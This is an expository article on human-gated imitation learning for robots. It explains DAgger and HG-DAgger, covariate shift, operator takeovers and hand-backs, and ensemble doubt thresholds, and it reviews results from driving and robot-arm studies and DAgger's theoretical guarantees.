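# Human-gated imitation learning in robots: when operators take over, and what the robot learns from it

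## What does it mean for a human to gate a robot's learning?

Human-gated imitation learning trains robots from human corrections. The robot attempts a task using what it has learned so far while a person, the operator, watches. The operator takes the controls whenever they think they should, corrects the problem, and lets the robot continue. Recordings of these corrections become training data for the next version of the robot's software. The "gate" is the switch that determines, at each moment, whether the human's commands or the robot's reach the motors. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) introduced the name in *HG-DAgger*, where they wanted a car to learn from a human driver's corrections.

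*DeMaVLA* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a current case at the appliance maker Midea. A two-armed robot folds crumpled shirts, pants, towels and skirts while an operator monitors each attempt. The operator takes over when the robot's state looks unsafe, unstable or clearly poor. Suppose a gripper has closed on the middle of a sleeve instead of a corner, and the shirt is starting to twist. Once the operator takes over, only the operator's commands move the robot. The operator grips the shirt again, returns it to a state from which folding can continue, and releases control. The system stores the camera images and the operator's movements from the correction. After a round of such sessions, the engineers add these recordings to the training set, train the robot further, and put it back to work folding laundry.

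Nearly all such projects begin by recording a person folding shirts flawlessly. This is simpler than having an operator take over while the robot works, but it often isn't enough because of how robots learn from examples.

### Behavior cloning and covariate shift

A robot's policy is the learned rule that maps what the robot observes to what it does. The folding robot's policy takes in images from three cameras, a written instruction and readings from the robot's joints. It outputs an action chunk, which is a short sequence of future arm commands. The policy is a large neural network, and training adjusts its internal numbers until the outputs are good.

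Behavior cloning judges how good a policy is by comparing it with human demonstrations. Someone performs the task through the robot, usually by steering it remotely, and the system records each observation with the action the human took. Training then searches for the policy whose outputs differ least, on average, from the human's actions on the recorded observations. This is ordinary supervised learning, the same procedure used to train a network to label photographs. Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes an early example, a converted Chevy van whose network learned to steer from a human driver's reactions.

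The analogy with photographs breaks down at one point. A network that mislabels one photograph does not thereby change the next photograph. A robot's action does change what the robot observes next. Take a car that has learned lane keeping from a competent driver:

1. The driver stayed near the middle of the lane, so nearly every recorded image shows a car in the middle of the lane.
2. The cloned policy is slightly off, as any learned policy is, and the car drifts a little to the left.
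3. The camera now delivers a view that few or no demonstrations contain. The policy still produces a steering command, but nothing in training made that command reliable, so the next error is likely to be larger.
4. The larger error carries the car further left, to views that are stranger still.

At step 3, the policy needs an example of steering back to the middle. The driver never supplied one because they drove well enough to stay there.

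This mismatch between the states in the training data and the states the robot's own policy leads it into is called covariate shift. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021), which credits Pomerleau with first observing it in 1989, describes a version with a more direct feedback loop. A car learns how to behave at a yellow light, and its policy receives its own previous action as one of its inputs. In the human recordings, a driver who was braking a moment ago is nearly always still braking, so the previous action predicts the next one very well and the network comes to depend on it. If the car then brakes once by mistake, that action becomes the next input, which favors more braking, and the car keeps braking.

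The usual check, measuring the policy's error on demonstrations held out from training, cannot detect this. Those demonstrations come from the same careful human, so a policy can score very well on them and still fail when it controls the robot. In the worst case, doubling the length of the task more than doubles the number of mistakes.

Spencer and colleagues argue that cloning can avoid covariate shift and work well when the network can reproduce the demonstrator's behavior exactly and there is plenty of data, since a policy that makes no errors never drifts. They say the hard cases are those where the network can't match the demonstrator and some states never come up when the demonstrator does the task. Collecting more ordinary demonstrations doesn't help in those cases, because none of them starts where the robot is stuck.

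### The DAgger loop

The remedy is to get human answers for the states that the robot itself reaches. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, turned this into an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. After a first round of plain demonstrations, it repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the states it visits.
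2. Have an expert label each of those states with the action the expert would have taken there.
3. Add the new pairs to all the pairs from earlier rounds.
4. Train the next policy on the whole collection.

In the lane example, the car drifts on the first run, the expert labels the drifted views "steer right", and the next policy trains on these examples, which the demonstrations lacked. If that policy fails somewhere new, the next round of labels covers that situation too. After the last round, the engineers keep the policy that does best in validation.

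In an optional refinement of DAgger's first step, the robot executes the expert's action with probability β (beta) at each time step, and its own policy's action with probability 1 − β. Ross and colleagues typically set β to 1 in the first round, which makes that round pure demonstration, and reduce it afterwards. If β halves each round, the robot executes the expert's action at every time step in the first round, about half of them in the second and a quarter in the third. Mixing helps because an early policy, trained on little data, makes mistakes that lead to situations a better policy would never reach, and labels collected there are largely wasted. In the simplest version, β drops from 1 to 0 after the first round.

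The coin toss determines only whose action the robot carries out. The expert still labels every state in the run, including those where the robot carried out its own action.

According to the survey *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025), the expert in DAgger was usually another algorithm, because labeling every sample would be too much work for a person. Ross and colleagues used a human expert for a kart-racing game and a planning program for Super Mario Bros. Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, point out that labeling a robot's run is also difficult because the person has to name the right command without seeing what it would have done. It is like steering with a wheel that is disconnected from the car. Drivers normally turn the wheel a bit, see what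 happens, and adjust.

Mixing in the expert's actions gives the driver control of the wheel, but only intermittently. With β at one half and ten decisions a second, control would change hands about five times a second. Kelly and colleagues worry that a human driver would feel this as lag in the controls, start to compensate, and so give labels that no longer reflect how they normally drive. Researchers could instead show the person slowed-down video of the robot's run, but Laskey and colleagues note that this rules out mixing.

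### Who works the switch

Letting the human drive for an uninterrupted stretch solves the feedback problem, since the person sees the effect of each command. It also raises the question of when those stretches should begin and end. One line of arithmetic covers the possible answers:

executed command = g × (human's command) + (1 − g) × (robot's command)

Here g is the gate, which is 1 when the human is in control and 0 when the robot is. DAgger with the coin toss fits this formula, with g drawn at random at every step, regardless of how the robot is doing. A car heading for a wall has the same chance of human control at the next step as a car cruising down an empty lane.

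The robot's software can instead decide when the human takes over, which Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) call "robot-gated" in *ThriftyDAgger*. The software computes a warning signal, such as how unfamiliar the present state is or how likely the policy is to fail from there, and calls the operator when the signal crosses a threshold. Until then the operator can do something else. The software usually also ends the human's turn. In *LazyDAgger* (2021), the operator steers until the system determines that the robot needs no more assistance. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, use separate functions for handing control to the human and taking it back. This makes sense because the software has only the state and the robot's proposed action to go on until the human takes part. Once the human is steering, it can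 also compare the human's action with the one the robot would have chosen, and take back control when the two agree closely.

In human gating, the operator sets g by judgment, without a threshold or formula. Cai and colleagues credit people with recognizing mistakes, foreseeing where a movement is heading, and stepping in less as the robot improves. But someone has to watch the whole time. Hoque and colleagues object that this is a heavy burden, that it becomes impractical when a few people must look after many robots, and that people may find it hard to tell when a robot needs help and when it can manage on its own again.

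Human gating also lets the operator influence which states get labeled. In DAgger, the expert labels every visited state, whereas in human-gated learning a state gets a human label only if the operator was in control at the time. The robot's policy still affects the selection, because it brings the robot to the sleeve or the lane edge where the operator steps in. But two equally skilled operators would build different training sets from the same robot if one tolerated more risk before taking over.

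Current papers often call all of this "DAgger-style" or simply DAgger, which can mislead a reader who knows the original. *RePO-VLA* (2026) reserves plain "DAgger" for labeling every visited state and uses "DAgger-style" for a corrective stretch that an expert provides after things have gone wrong. Some recent systems also make the switch between robot and operator less abrupt. In *BlenDAgger* (Smith, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the operator decides when to step in, but the system then blends the two commands in changing proportions, so g can take values between 0 and 1 while the operator is correcting.

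### Taking over and handing back

The operator decides when to take control (the takeover) and when to return it (the hand-back). The period in between is the intervention. In the car that Kelly and colleagues used, the driver took over by turning the steering wheel and handed back control by pressing a button.

Before a takeover, the recording pairs observations with the robot's own actions and contains no human labels. The human labels start at the takeover, so its timing determines where the examples of recovery begin. They start with a slight turn of the wheel if the driver catches a drifting car early, and with a swerve if the driver waits until the car is half off the road.

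The robot's actions before the operator takes over are hard to use as training data. The last of them led to the trouble, and *RePO-VLA* warns against training on those as if an expert had produced them, but the earlier ones may have been good. In a separate paper on learning from expert interventions, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues build on the idea that the operator's decision not to step in is also feedback.

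Human labels stop when the operator hands control back to the robot, so the timing of the hand-back determines which behavior the labels cover. If the operator lets go as soon as the shirt lies flat, the recording contains only the recovery. Keeping control for another two folds adds ordinary folding, much like the original demonstrations. The timing also affects which states the robot visits next, because the robot resumes from wherever the operator left things.

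The operator's decisions about when to take over and when to let go can together carry information about the task. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) starts from the intuition that people tend to step in when a robot has difficulty entering a bottleneck, a part of the task that demands precision, and let go once it is through. If so, the start and end of an intervention mark the bottleneck, and the operator's actions in between show a way through it.

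A correction does not always begin the moment an operator takes over. In *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training*, Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2026) work with robot hands that have 20 controllable joints each. When an operator takes over such a hand, their own fingers are seldom in the same position as the robot's. The robot's fingers then jump to match, so the first moments of the recorded correction may show only the fingers lining up. To prevent this, the team moves the robot back to a stored state from before the failure, shows the operator both hand poses so that they can align them, and blends from the old hand command to the operator's over two seconds. The recorded recovery can then begin from an earlier state than the one that prompted the takeover.

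Systems also differ in how they use recordings of human control and robot control. Hoque and colleagues train the policy only on the human-controlled data but use both kinds to estimate the risk of failure. Smith and colleagues, in their simulated tasks, draw half of the training samples from the interventions and half from a pool of original demonstrations and robot-controlled stretches. HG-DAgger adds the operator's actions to the initial demonstrations and discards the robot-controlled stretches.

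## How does HG-DAgger work, and what did it show?

HG-DAgger keeps DAgger's training loop but lets the human decide when to take over. DAgger switches control between the human and the learned policy at random, which Kelly and colleagues expected would make people drive badly.

### The trouble with sharing the wheel

A driver who feels lag in the controls tends to turn the wheel further. Kelly and colleagues cite research on pilots, who can make an aircraft oscillate by repeatedly overcorrecting. Pilots often notice when an automatic system alters their inputs and respond more forcefully, so the pilot and the system work against each other.

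Imitation learning makes this worse because the overcorrections become training labels. Suppose only about half of a driver's commands get through, so the driver learns to turn the wheel twice as far. The policy copies these exaggerated turns. When it later drives alone, all of its commands get through and the car swerves.

Randomly switching control between the human and the policy can make a car unstable, even if each would keep it stable when driving alone.

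Tuning β, the probability that the car executes the human's command, may not solve these problems. A high β gives the driver most of the control, which should improve the labels and make training safer, but at β = 1 the policy never drives and DAgger becomes behavior cloning. A low β lets the policy make its own mistakes, but this means a half-trained policy is driving a real car. Kelly and colleagues doubt that anyone can pick a good value in advance for a new task. Searching for one on a physical car is expensive and affects safety during training, and they think there may be no value that is both safe enough and good enough for learning.

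### The gate and the data set

Kelly and colleagues describe the driver's decisions with a permitted set P, which contains the states in which the driver is content to leave the robot in control. If xₜ is the state of the car and its surroundings at time t, the gate is

g(xₜ) = 1 if xₜ is outside P, and 0 if xₜ is inside P

No one has to specify P, because the driver sets g directly with the steering wheel and the hand-back button. The formula simplifies what the driver does. For instance, it assumes that the driver always reacts the same way to the same situation, whether they have just sat down or have been watching for three hours.

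With this gate, the general formula for the executed command becomes, in round i of training,

πᵢ(xₜ) = g(xₜ) × H(xₜ) + (1 − g(xₜ)) × Nᵢ(oₜ)

Here H(xₜ) is the action the human takes in state xₜ. Nᵢ is the learned policy in round i (N stands for "novice"), and Nᵢ(oₜ) is the action it proposes. The combination πᵢ is the rollout policy, which drives the car while the system collects data.

The human's action depends on xₜ, but the policy's action depends on oₜ, the observation it receives, which contains less than a person perceives. In the driving study, the policy received only seven numbers: the car's distance from the median, its heading, its speed, the distances to the two edges of its lane, and the distance to the next car ahead in each lane. If a driver brakes for something that none of those numbers captures, the policy cannot learn when to do the same.

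The data collected in round i are

Dᵢ = all pairs (oₜ, H(xₜ)) from that round for which g(xₜ) = 1

Each training example pairs what the policy would have observed with what the human did. If the driver steers for 4 seconds of a one-minute run, only those 4 seconds enter the training set. Kelly and colleagues do not prove that DAgger's theoretical guarantee still holds when the rest of the run is unlabeled.

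The full algorithm runs as follows:

1. A person demonstrates the task. These demonstrations form the initial data set D, and behavior cloning on D produces the first policy, N₁.
2. The policy drives a number of runs while the person watches. Whenever the person is in control, the system records their actions with the matching observations.
3. At the moment of each takeover, the system also logs how uncertain the policy was. This number is the policy's doubt.
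4. At the end of the round, the system adds the new pairs to D and trains the next policy on everything in D.
5. After the last round, the algorithm returns the final policy and a doubt threshold that it computes from the log.

Because the policy first trains on demonstrations, the driver does not have to correct an untrained policy's mistakes, many of which would disappear with a little training.

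HG-DAgger depends on the person noticing trouble and reacting in time, since nothing else stops the policy during training. Kelly and colleagues state in a footnote that it is therefore unsuitable for real-world domains where the human expert can't quickly identify and react to unsafe situations. An operator has plenty of time to react when a folding robot twists a sleeve, but may not when a fast drone heads for a branch.

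### Doubt and the threshold τ

The final policy drives without supervision, so it helps to know where it is likely to fail. HG-DAgger estimates this from disagreement within the policy, which is an ensemble of neural networks that each propose an action for the same observation. The networks should propose similar actions where training data are plentiful, but their proposals spread out where data are thin because little constrains them there.

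To turn that spread into one number, the system computes the covariance matrix of the networks' outputs. The main diagonal of this matrix holds the variance of each output, which for the car means one variance for the steering angle and one for the speed. Doubt is the length of the vector that these variances form:

doubt(oₜ) = √(v₁² + v₂²)

If the steering variance v₁ is 0.03 and the speed variance v₂ is 0.04, the doubt is 0.05.

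Kelly and colleagues expect danger where doubt is high, for two reasons. A policy tends to perform badly where it has few examples, and examples are often few because good drivers avoid dangerous places. But doubt can also be low in a dangerous place, because all the networks learn from the same labels and can agree on the same mistake.

A doubt value of 0.05 means little without a threshold for how much doubt is too much. EnsembleDAgger, an earlier method on which HG-DAgger builds, let the policy act only while its doubt was below a threshold but offered no way to choose the threshold. HG-DAgger sets the threshold, τ (tau), to the mean of the last quarter of the doubt values logged at takeovers, so with 40 takeovers in the log it is the average of the last ten. Early values are less relevant because operators were taking over from policies that training has since replaced. By the late takeovers,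 the policy was much like the final one. Using a quarter of the log is a compromise between having enough values and having relevant ones.

The estimated permitted set, P̂, contains every state where the policy's doubt is at most the threshold τ. Because τ is a mean, some logged takeovers will normally have happened at lower doubt, and P̂ counts those states as permitted even though the driver took the wheel there. The threshold also depends on the driver's tolerance for risk, since the driver chose when to take over.

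HG-DAgger does not use doubt to decide who steers during training. Kelly and colleagues used the doubt threshold τ only to assess the finished policy. They suggest that a later system could monitor doubt while the policy drives alone and switch to a more cautious controller when doubt rises too high.

### The driving study

The car had to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane, one-way road without hitting them or leaving the road. During training, the stationary cars were about 30 meters apart, each in a randomly chosen lane. The policy set the car's steering angle and speed.

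Kelly and colleagues compared HG-DAgger with DAgger and behavior cloning. All three started from the same policy, trained on 10,000 human action labels, and then went through five more rounds of about 2,000 labels each. HG-DAgger's last round produced fewer than 2,000 because the policy by then got into trouble too rarely. For DAgger, β, the probability that the human's command takes effect at a given time step, started at 0.85 and was multiplied by 0.85 after each round, so it was still about 44% in the fifth round.

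In simulation, the team tested every intermediate policy on the same eight obstacle layouts. Collisions and road departures fell faster and more steadily with HG-DAgger than with the other two methods. DAgger's results became erratic in the later rounds, and Kelly and colleagues suspect that the driver had begun to feel the lag and to give worse labels. This is consistent with how often control changes hands. With a coin toss at every step, the probability of a change from one step to the next is 2β(1 − β), which rises from about 26% in the first round to 49% in the fifth. But the policy also drives more in the later rounds, so the car spends more time in unusual positions, which could also disrupt the learning. The study doesn't measure label quality separately.

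Comparing the methods by number of human labels favors HG-DAgger. Its driver produces no labels while the policy drives, so collecting the same 2,000 labels takes more driving time than with DAgger, and this time increases as the policy improves. Someone paying for the driver's hours would want to see the results plotted against time.

To test the doubt threshold, the team started the final policy from random positions inside and outside P̂, the estimated permitted set. Both groups came from the same limited range of headings, speeds and positions, so that the starts outside P̂ would not be unreasonably dangerous. The policy had about 0.6 collisions and 0.6 road departures per kilometer after starts inside P̂, compared with about 7.5 collisions and 12.1 road departures after starts outside. When the car left the road, it stayed off for an average of 1.6 seconds after a start inside P̂ and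 3.7 seconds after a start outside.

These differences are large, but the range of starting positions may explain part of them. Runs started up to 6 meters to either side of the median, while the road had two 3-meter lanes, so some runs may have begun off the road. If the policy's doubt was high there, those runs would add to the count of road departures outside P̂ without showing that doubt can identify subtle risks.

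A second test of τ comes closer to that. The team drew maps of the area around the car, marked each point as permitted or not according to the policy's doubt, and compared the maps with the actual positions of obstacles and road edges. Over 40 random layouts, τ was close to the best possible threshold on every measure they checked. A moderately higher threshold marked dangerous areas as safe, and a lower one marked safe areas as dangerous. The comparison counts every empty stretch of road as safe, but a car on clear road can already be unable to avoid a crash.

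Kelly and colleagues also trained and tested policies on a real car, an MG-GS sport utility vehicle. The obstacles existed only in software. One person sat ready as a safety driver while another, who could see the simulated road and obstacles, supplied the expert actions through a second steering wheel and set of pedals. The test used five obstacle layouts:

| Method | Collisions | Road departures | Difference from human steering |
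| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behavior cloning | 1 | 6 | 0.1173 |
| DAgger | 1 | 1 | 0.1057 |
| HG-DAgger | 0 | 0 | 0.0834 |

The last column is the Bhattacharyya distance, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are and equals zero when they are identical. Here it compares each policy's steering angles with the human driver's. HG-DAgger's steering was about 21% closer to the human's than DAgger's.

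Kelly and colleagues warn that they have too little on-vehicle data for statistical confidence and treat the result as a reason for further testing. At DAgger's published rate, one collision corresponds to about one kilometer of driving, so HG-DAgger beat DAgger by one collision and one road departure over roughly that distance. A policy that crashed once per kilometer on average would still have about a 37% chance of completing any given kilometer without a crash. The gap between behavior cloning's six road departures and HG-DAgger's zero is harder to attribute to chance, but DAgger also beat behavior cloning.

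The study is good evidence that corrections improve a driving policy more than the same number of ordinary demonstrations do, and reasonable evidence that a human gate works better than switching control at random with this β schedule. It includes no comparison with a software-controlled gate, such as EnsembleDAgger's.

### From one car to robot arms

By 2025 and 2026, robotics groups were using HG-DAgger to improve vision-language-action models (VLAs), often π0 or its successor π0.5. A VLA is a large pretrained policy that turns camera images and a text instruction into robot actions. These models can attempt many tasks after pretraining, but they often fail at a particular task in a particular workplace, and human corrections help reduce those failures. These versions of HG-DAgger keep the human gate and the retraining, but they generally train one large model, without the ensemble or its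 doubt threshold.

A robot arm also needs a replacement for the steering wheel. RLinf's *Using HG-DAgger with Franka*, a guide for a software framework that trains robots, uses a SpaceMouse to control a single Franka arm. The SpaceMouse is a knob on a desktop base that the operator pushes, pulls and twists to move the gripper in the same direction. The operator first uses it to demonstrate a pick-and-place task, and the software fine-tunes π0 on those demonstrations. The robot then attempts the task itself, and the operator can take over with the same device. For a pair of Franka arms, RLinf's *Dual Franka PICO Collection and DAgger* replaces the SpaceMouse with two PICO virtual-reality controllers, one for each arm. Robot hands with many joints need an interface that also captures the operator's finger movements. *DexHiL* (2026) uses a lightweight one, and its training procedure samples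 corrective segments at a higher rate than their share of the data.

In *Compliant Residual DAgger*, Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025) let a person make small, gentle corrections without interrupting the policy. The arm yields to the person's push, and the system records the difference between the policy's motion and the corrected one. This suits tasks such as inserting a part, where taking full control could break a contact that the policy had already made correctly.

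### Which actions become training data

RLinf's recipe uses a setting that saves only the expert's steps, which was HG-DAgger's original rule. But a VLA usually outputs actions in chunks, and a chunk can begin while the robot is in control and end after the human has taken over.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by keeping only chunks in which every action came from the human. Its two-armed AgiBot robots run π0 at 30 actions per second, and each chunk covers one second. The system marks every recorded frame as human or robot, then finds each starting point that begins 30 consecutive human frames. A two-second correction in the middle of a run has 60 human frames and yields 31 such starting points. A half-second correction yields none, so it adds no training data even if it saved the task.

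The team discards data in three other ways. It stores only successful runs, so a good correction is lost if something else goes wrong later. It skips the first few starting points after each takeover, where the operator may still be hesitating. During training, it also ignores the examples in each batch that the policy currently predicts worst, after finding that roughly 5 to 10% of samples had unusually high errors. Some of those are probably bad recordings, but others may be corrections that differ sharply from what the policy would have done, which could be the most useful for training. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a large error doesn't by itself show that the human's action was wrong.

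Even after years of progress in pretrained models, operators using HG-DAgger did far more than make occasional corrections. In the stored runs, human actions made up between 40% of the frames, for a phone-charging task, and 75%, for arranging flowers.

*SOP* (2026), a training system that its developers tested on AgiBot robots, uses the name HG-DAgger for training on a broader mixture of data. It puts the interventions in a shared store with the robots' own runs and earlier human demonstrations, and trains the policy on samples from all three. Each task gets an equal share of the training. Within a task, the system samples more new robot experience when the policy's errors across the whole pool of recent data are high, but it always takes at least a fifth of the samples from the older demonstrations. Yu and colleagues' system instead measures error on single examples and excludes those where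 it is high.

### Many robots, one policy

In both systems, several robots attempt a task at once under human supervision and contribute to the same policy. Their recordings go to a central store, where a cluster of processors keeps training the policy while the robots work. All the robots then receive the updated policy, so an operator's correction to one robot can later change how the others behave.

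The systems differ in where the policy runs. Yu and colleagues run it on cloud servers, which receive each robot's camera images and send back actions. During a human intervention, the robot stops requesting actions. In *SOP*, each robot runs its own copy of the policy and downloads new weights from the central learner, usually within seconds or tens of seconds of their release. It switches to the new version at a safe moment, such as between attempts, so that the policy doesn't change halfway through a fold.

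Yu and colleagues tested their version on five tasks: arranging flowers in a vase, folding a T-shirt, plugging in a charger and handling the phone and its cable, assembling a stool with a screwdriver, and packing a phone with its accessories. They began with policies fine-tuned on demonstrations and then ran HG-DAgger with fleets of different sizes. For the three harder tasks, they also trained a policy on the pooled data from all the fleet sizes. They evaluated every policy on two robots that had contributed no training data, with 120 attempts per task and no human help. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded, with the success rate of six human operators controlling the robots remotely in the last column:

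| Task | Demonstrations only | 1 robot | 4 robots | 8 robots | 16 robots | Pooled data | Human operators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flowers | 35.8 | 85.8 | 90.8 | 98.3 | – | – | 90.8 |
| T-shirt | 65.0 | 76.7 | 80.8 | 85.8 | – | – | 82.5 |
| Phone charging | 15.8 | 0.8 | 59.2 | 59.2 | – | 60.0 | 71.7 |
| Stool | 63.3 | 1.7 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 63.3 | 81.7 | 83.3 |
| Phone packing | 1.7 | 1.7 | 32.5 | 65.0 | 67.5 | 79.2 | 75.0 |

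With the best HG-DAgger policy for each task, average success rose from 36.3% to 81.0%. This nearly matches the human operators' average of 80.7%, as one might expect from a method that copies people.

Surprisingly, corrections from a single robot reduced success at stool assembly from 63.3% to 1.7% and left the policy almost unable to do the phone-charging task. Yu and colleagues suggest that the policy adapted too closely to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits, which did not carry over to the two test robots. Another possible cause is that they trained only on intervention chunks at this stage, whereas the original HG-DAgger adds the corrections to the demonstrations and trains on both. A policy that sees only one robot's corrections may lose skills it learned from the demonstrations. *SOP* keeps demonstrations in the mixture, and there a single robot reached 80.5% on grocery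 restocking after three hours. This comparison doesn't settle the cause, because the tasks and tests differ too much and neither study varied only the share of demonstrations.

Adding robots helped at first, but on some tasks it stopped helping. For phone charging, eight robots did no better than four, and for stool assembly, 16 did worse than eight, even though the larger fleets had more data because each robot collected data for the same length of time. Yu and colleagues suggest that people may have had trouble monitoring and correcting so many robots, though they also mention changes in the data that the larger fleets collected.

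Their results can't show how much of the gain came from the corrections themselves, because the HG-DAgger policies had more human data than the policies they started from. *SOP* compares HG-DAgger with adding more ordinary demonstrations. Starting from a policy with about 57% success, the team added 80 hours of demonstrations and reached 61.2%. Three hours of HG-DAgger from a nearly identical starting point reached 80.0%. The three hours are clock time, and these smaller experiments used up to four robots, so the fairer comparison may be 80 hours against about 12. Practice with corrections still has a large advantage on that basis.

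The same system reached success rates between 94% and 98% with ten robots sharing one policy across grocery restocking, laundry folding and box assembly. It also learned faster with more robots. On restocking alone, four robots reached 80% success in 72 minutes, about 2.4 times as fast as one robot, which took 174 minutes.

### What it costs, and what comes after it

Each of those robots needs a workspace, maintenance and someone to watch it. Han, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-UMI*, try to get the benefit of targeted corrections without running a robot. A person performs the task with a handheld gripper that carries a camera. The current policy receives the same camera images and predicts actions, but nothing carries them out. When the person's movement differs enough from the policy's predictions, the system flags the situation and the person records a further demonstration from there.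 The team reports collecting data 5.63 times faster than with HG-DAgger on a real robot, with better performance on a table-clearing task. However, because the policy never moves anything, the recordings include the situations its mistakes would typically lead to only if the person happens to recreate them.

Other teams use HG-DAgger as an intermediate stage of training. Yu and colleagues trained their HG-DAgger policies further on the robots' own successful runs, giving extra weight to moments that resembled recent failures. People reset the scenes and marked each attempt as a success or a failure, but they gave no more corrections. Average success rose from 81.0% to 97.3%. This later stage included the study's largest fleet, 96 robots, which raised the success rate for phone packing from 79.2% to 98.3%.

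In *Stable and Efficient Real-World Online VLA Post-Training via Asynchronous Replay-Anchored Policy Improvement*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used HG-DAgger as the baseline for their own method. They trained one π0.5 policy on five tasks that involved putting objects in a basket and stacking blocks. Their method also learns from human corrections, but it uses reinforcement learning to estimate which recorded actions, including the robot's own and those from failed attempts, lead to success. It raised the success rate from 52% to 88% and outperformed HG-DAgger, mainly because it did better on the harder tasks.

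## Does human gating keep DAgger's guarantee?

In general, human gating does not keep DAgger's guarantee, which requires expert labels for the states that the learned policy visits. A human-gated system gets labels only when the operator is in control, so a policy can learn to recover from trouble perfectly without learning to avoid it. HG-DAgger's initial demonstrations can close this gap, but only if they cover the right situations.

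### What DAgger guarantees

Ross and colleagues judge a policy by its total cost over a task of T time steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1. Their bounds depend on the error rate ε (epsilon), the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the expert. If a cloned policy has error rate ε on the states that the expert visits, then

cost of the policy ≤ cost of the expert + T² × ε

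One factor of T comes from the number of steps at which the first mistake can happen, and the other from the number of later steps which that mistake can spoil. A policy that has error rate ε on the states it visits itself satisfies a different bound:

cost of the policy ≤ cost of the expert + u × T × ε

Here, u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. If the expert can bring a drifting car back within three steps, u is about 3, however long the drive is. If one wrong action can send the car off a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the second bound is no better than the first.

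The table shows both bounds for an error rate of 0.1%. Each action that differs from the expert's counts as one error, so u is at most 1. The third column comes from an example that Ross and colleagues cite, in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the item before. During training, the previous item is always correct. Afterwards, the program relies on its own last prediction, so one error leads to more.

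| Steps | Behavior cloning, worst-case bound | Expected mistakes in the sequence example | Bound with 0.1% error on the policy's own states |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 10 | 4.7 | 0.1 |
| 200 | 40 | 17.7 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 284 | 1 |

The comparison makes the last column look slightly better than it should, because 0.1% error is harder to reach on the policy's own states than on the expert's. But Ross and colleagues saw the same pattern in their experiments. In the kart-racing game, more laps of human driving did not improve the cloned policy, since the laps were nearly all alike. DAgger's policy stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds. The cloned Super Mario player often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching them.

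To show that DAgger finds a policy with few errors on its own states, Ross and colleagues treat training as a repeated game. In each round the current policy drives, and its loss is its error on the states it reached. Regret compares these losses with those of the best single policy chosen in hindsight:

average regret = average loss of the policies, each on its own states − average loss of the best single policy on all those states

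A method is no-regret if its average regret shrinks to zero over the rounds. Retraining on all the data so far has this property if the loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upward like a bowl around the best parameter values. The loss of a large neural network isn't strongly convex, so the theory is only a guide for such networks.

If ε_N is the loss of the best single policy after N rounds and γ_N is the average regret, then at least one of the N policies has a loss of at most ε_N + γ_N on the states it visits. This is because the lowest loss among the N policies is no higher than their average loss, which equals ε_N + γ_N by the definition of regret.

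This argument needs three things:

- The expert labels the states that the learner's runs visit.
- The update is no-regret.
- The average of β, the probability that the expert's action takes effect, goes to zero over the rounds. Otherwise the training states partly reflect the expert's driving.

### Where human gating departs from this

Human gating can leave very few states labeled. If each run lasts 1,000 steps and the operator takes over in 10% of runs, for 20 steps each time, only 2 in every 1,000 states get a human label. These states are far from a random sample, since they all come from moments when the operator was unhappy with the robot or was fixing the problem.

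The operator also keeps the robot away from states it would reach alone. An unsupervised car that leaves its lane may drive onto the shoulder and then into the ditch. During training, the operator prevents this by taking the wheel before the car reaches the shoulder, so the recordings contain no examples of getting off it. With β at zero, DAgger would let the car drive onto the shoulder and record what the expert would do there.

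A bound on the second effect follows from adapting a lemma that Ross and colleagues use for random switching, though none of the papers discussed here gives this bound. Let p be the fraction of supervised runs with at least one takeover. The bound concerns the L1 distance between two distributions of states, which is the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all states. This distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they don't overlap.

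1. Pair each supervised run with an imaginary run in which the same policy drives alone, from the same start and with the same chance events.
2. The two runs are identical until the first takeover. If the operator never takes over, they are identical to the end.
3. Both distributions therefore share a part with weight 1 − p. Call its distribution s. The supervised distribution is (1 − p)s + pa and the unsupervised one is (1 − p)s + pb, where a and b describe the runs in which a takeover happens or would have happened.
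4. The difference is p(a − b). Since a and b are at most 2 apart, the supervised and unsupervised distributions are at most 2p apart.

If operators take over in 10% of runs, the distance is at most 0.2, and the policy's error rate with and without supervision can differ by at most half of that, or 0.1. A policy that errs in 1% of supervised states could therefore err in up to 11% of states when it drives alone. Over 1,000 steps, that is up to 110 errors instead of 10, so the bound is reassuring only when takeovers are very rare.

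Even then, the bound doesn't restore DAgger's guarantee. It describes which states the robot visits, but the operator labels only a small fraction of them, so nobody can check the 1% from intervention data. Ross and colleagues can also make the expert's share of control vanish by choosing β, whereas nobody chooses p. It falls if the policy improves, which is what the guarantee was supposed to establish, but it also falls if the operator dozes off. In that case p is zero and the two distributions match exactly, even though the car may be about to leave the road.

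### What interventions alone can teach

*Learning from Interventions*, by Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, analyzes what a learner can achieve with different parts of the intervention data. It assumes that the operator considers some state-action pairs good enough, and that the operator leaves the robot alone while it stays in this region, takes over as soon as it exits, and steers it back. The analysis ends the robot's run at the takeover to separate the states the robot reached by itself from those the human led it to.

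The policy can then go wrong in two ways, each with its own loss. The first loss penalizes misjudging which situations and actions are good enough, and the learner infers that loss from when the operator does and doesn't step in. The second penalizes choosing a different action from the operator's during an intervention.

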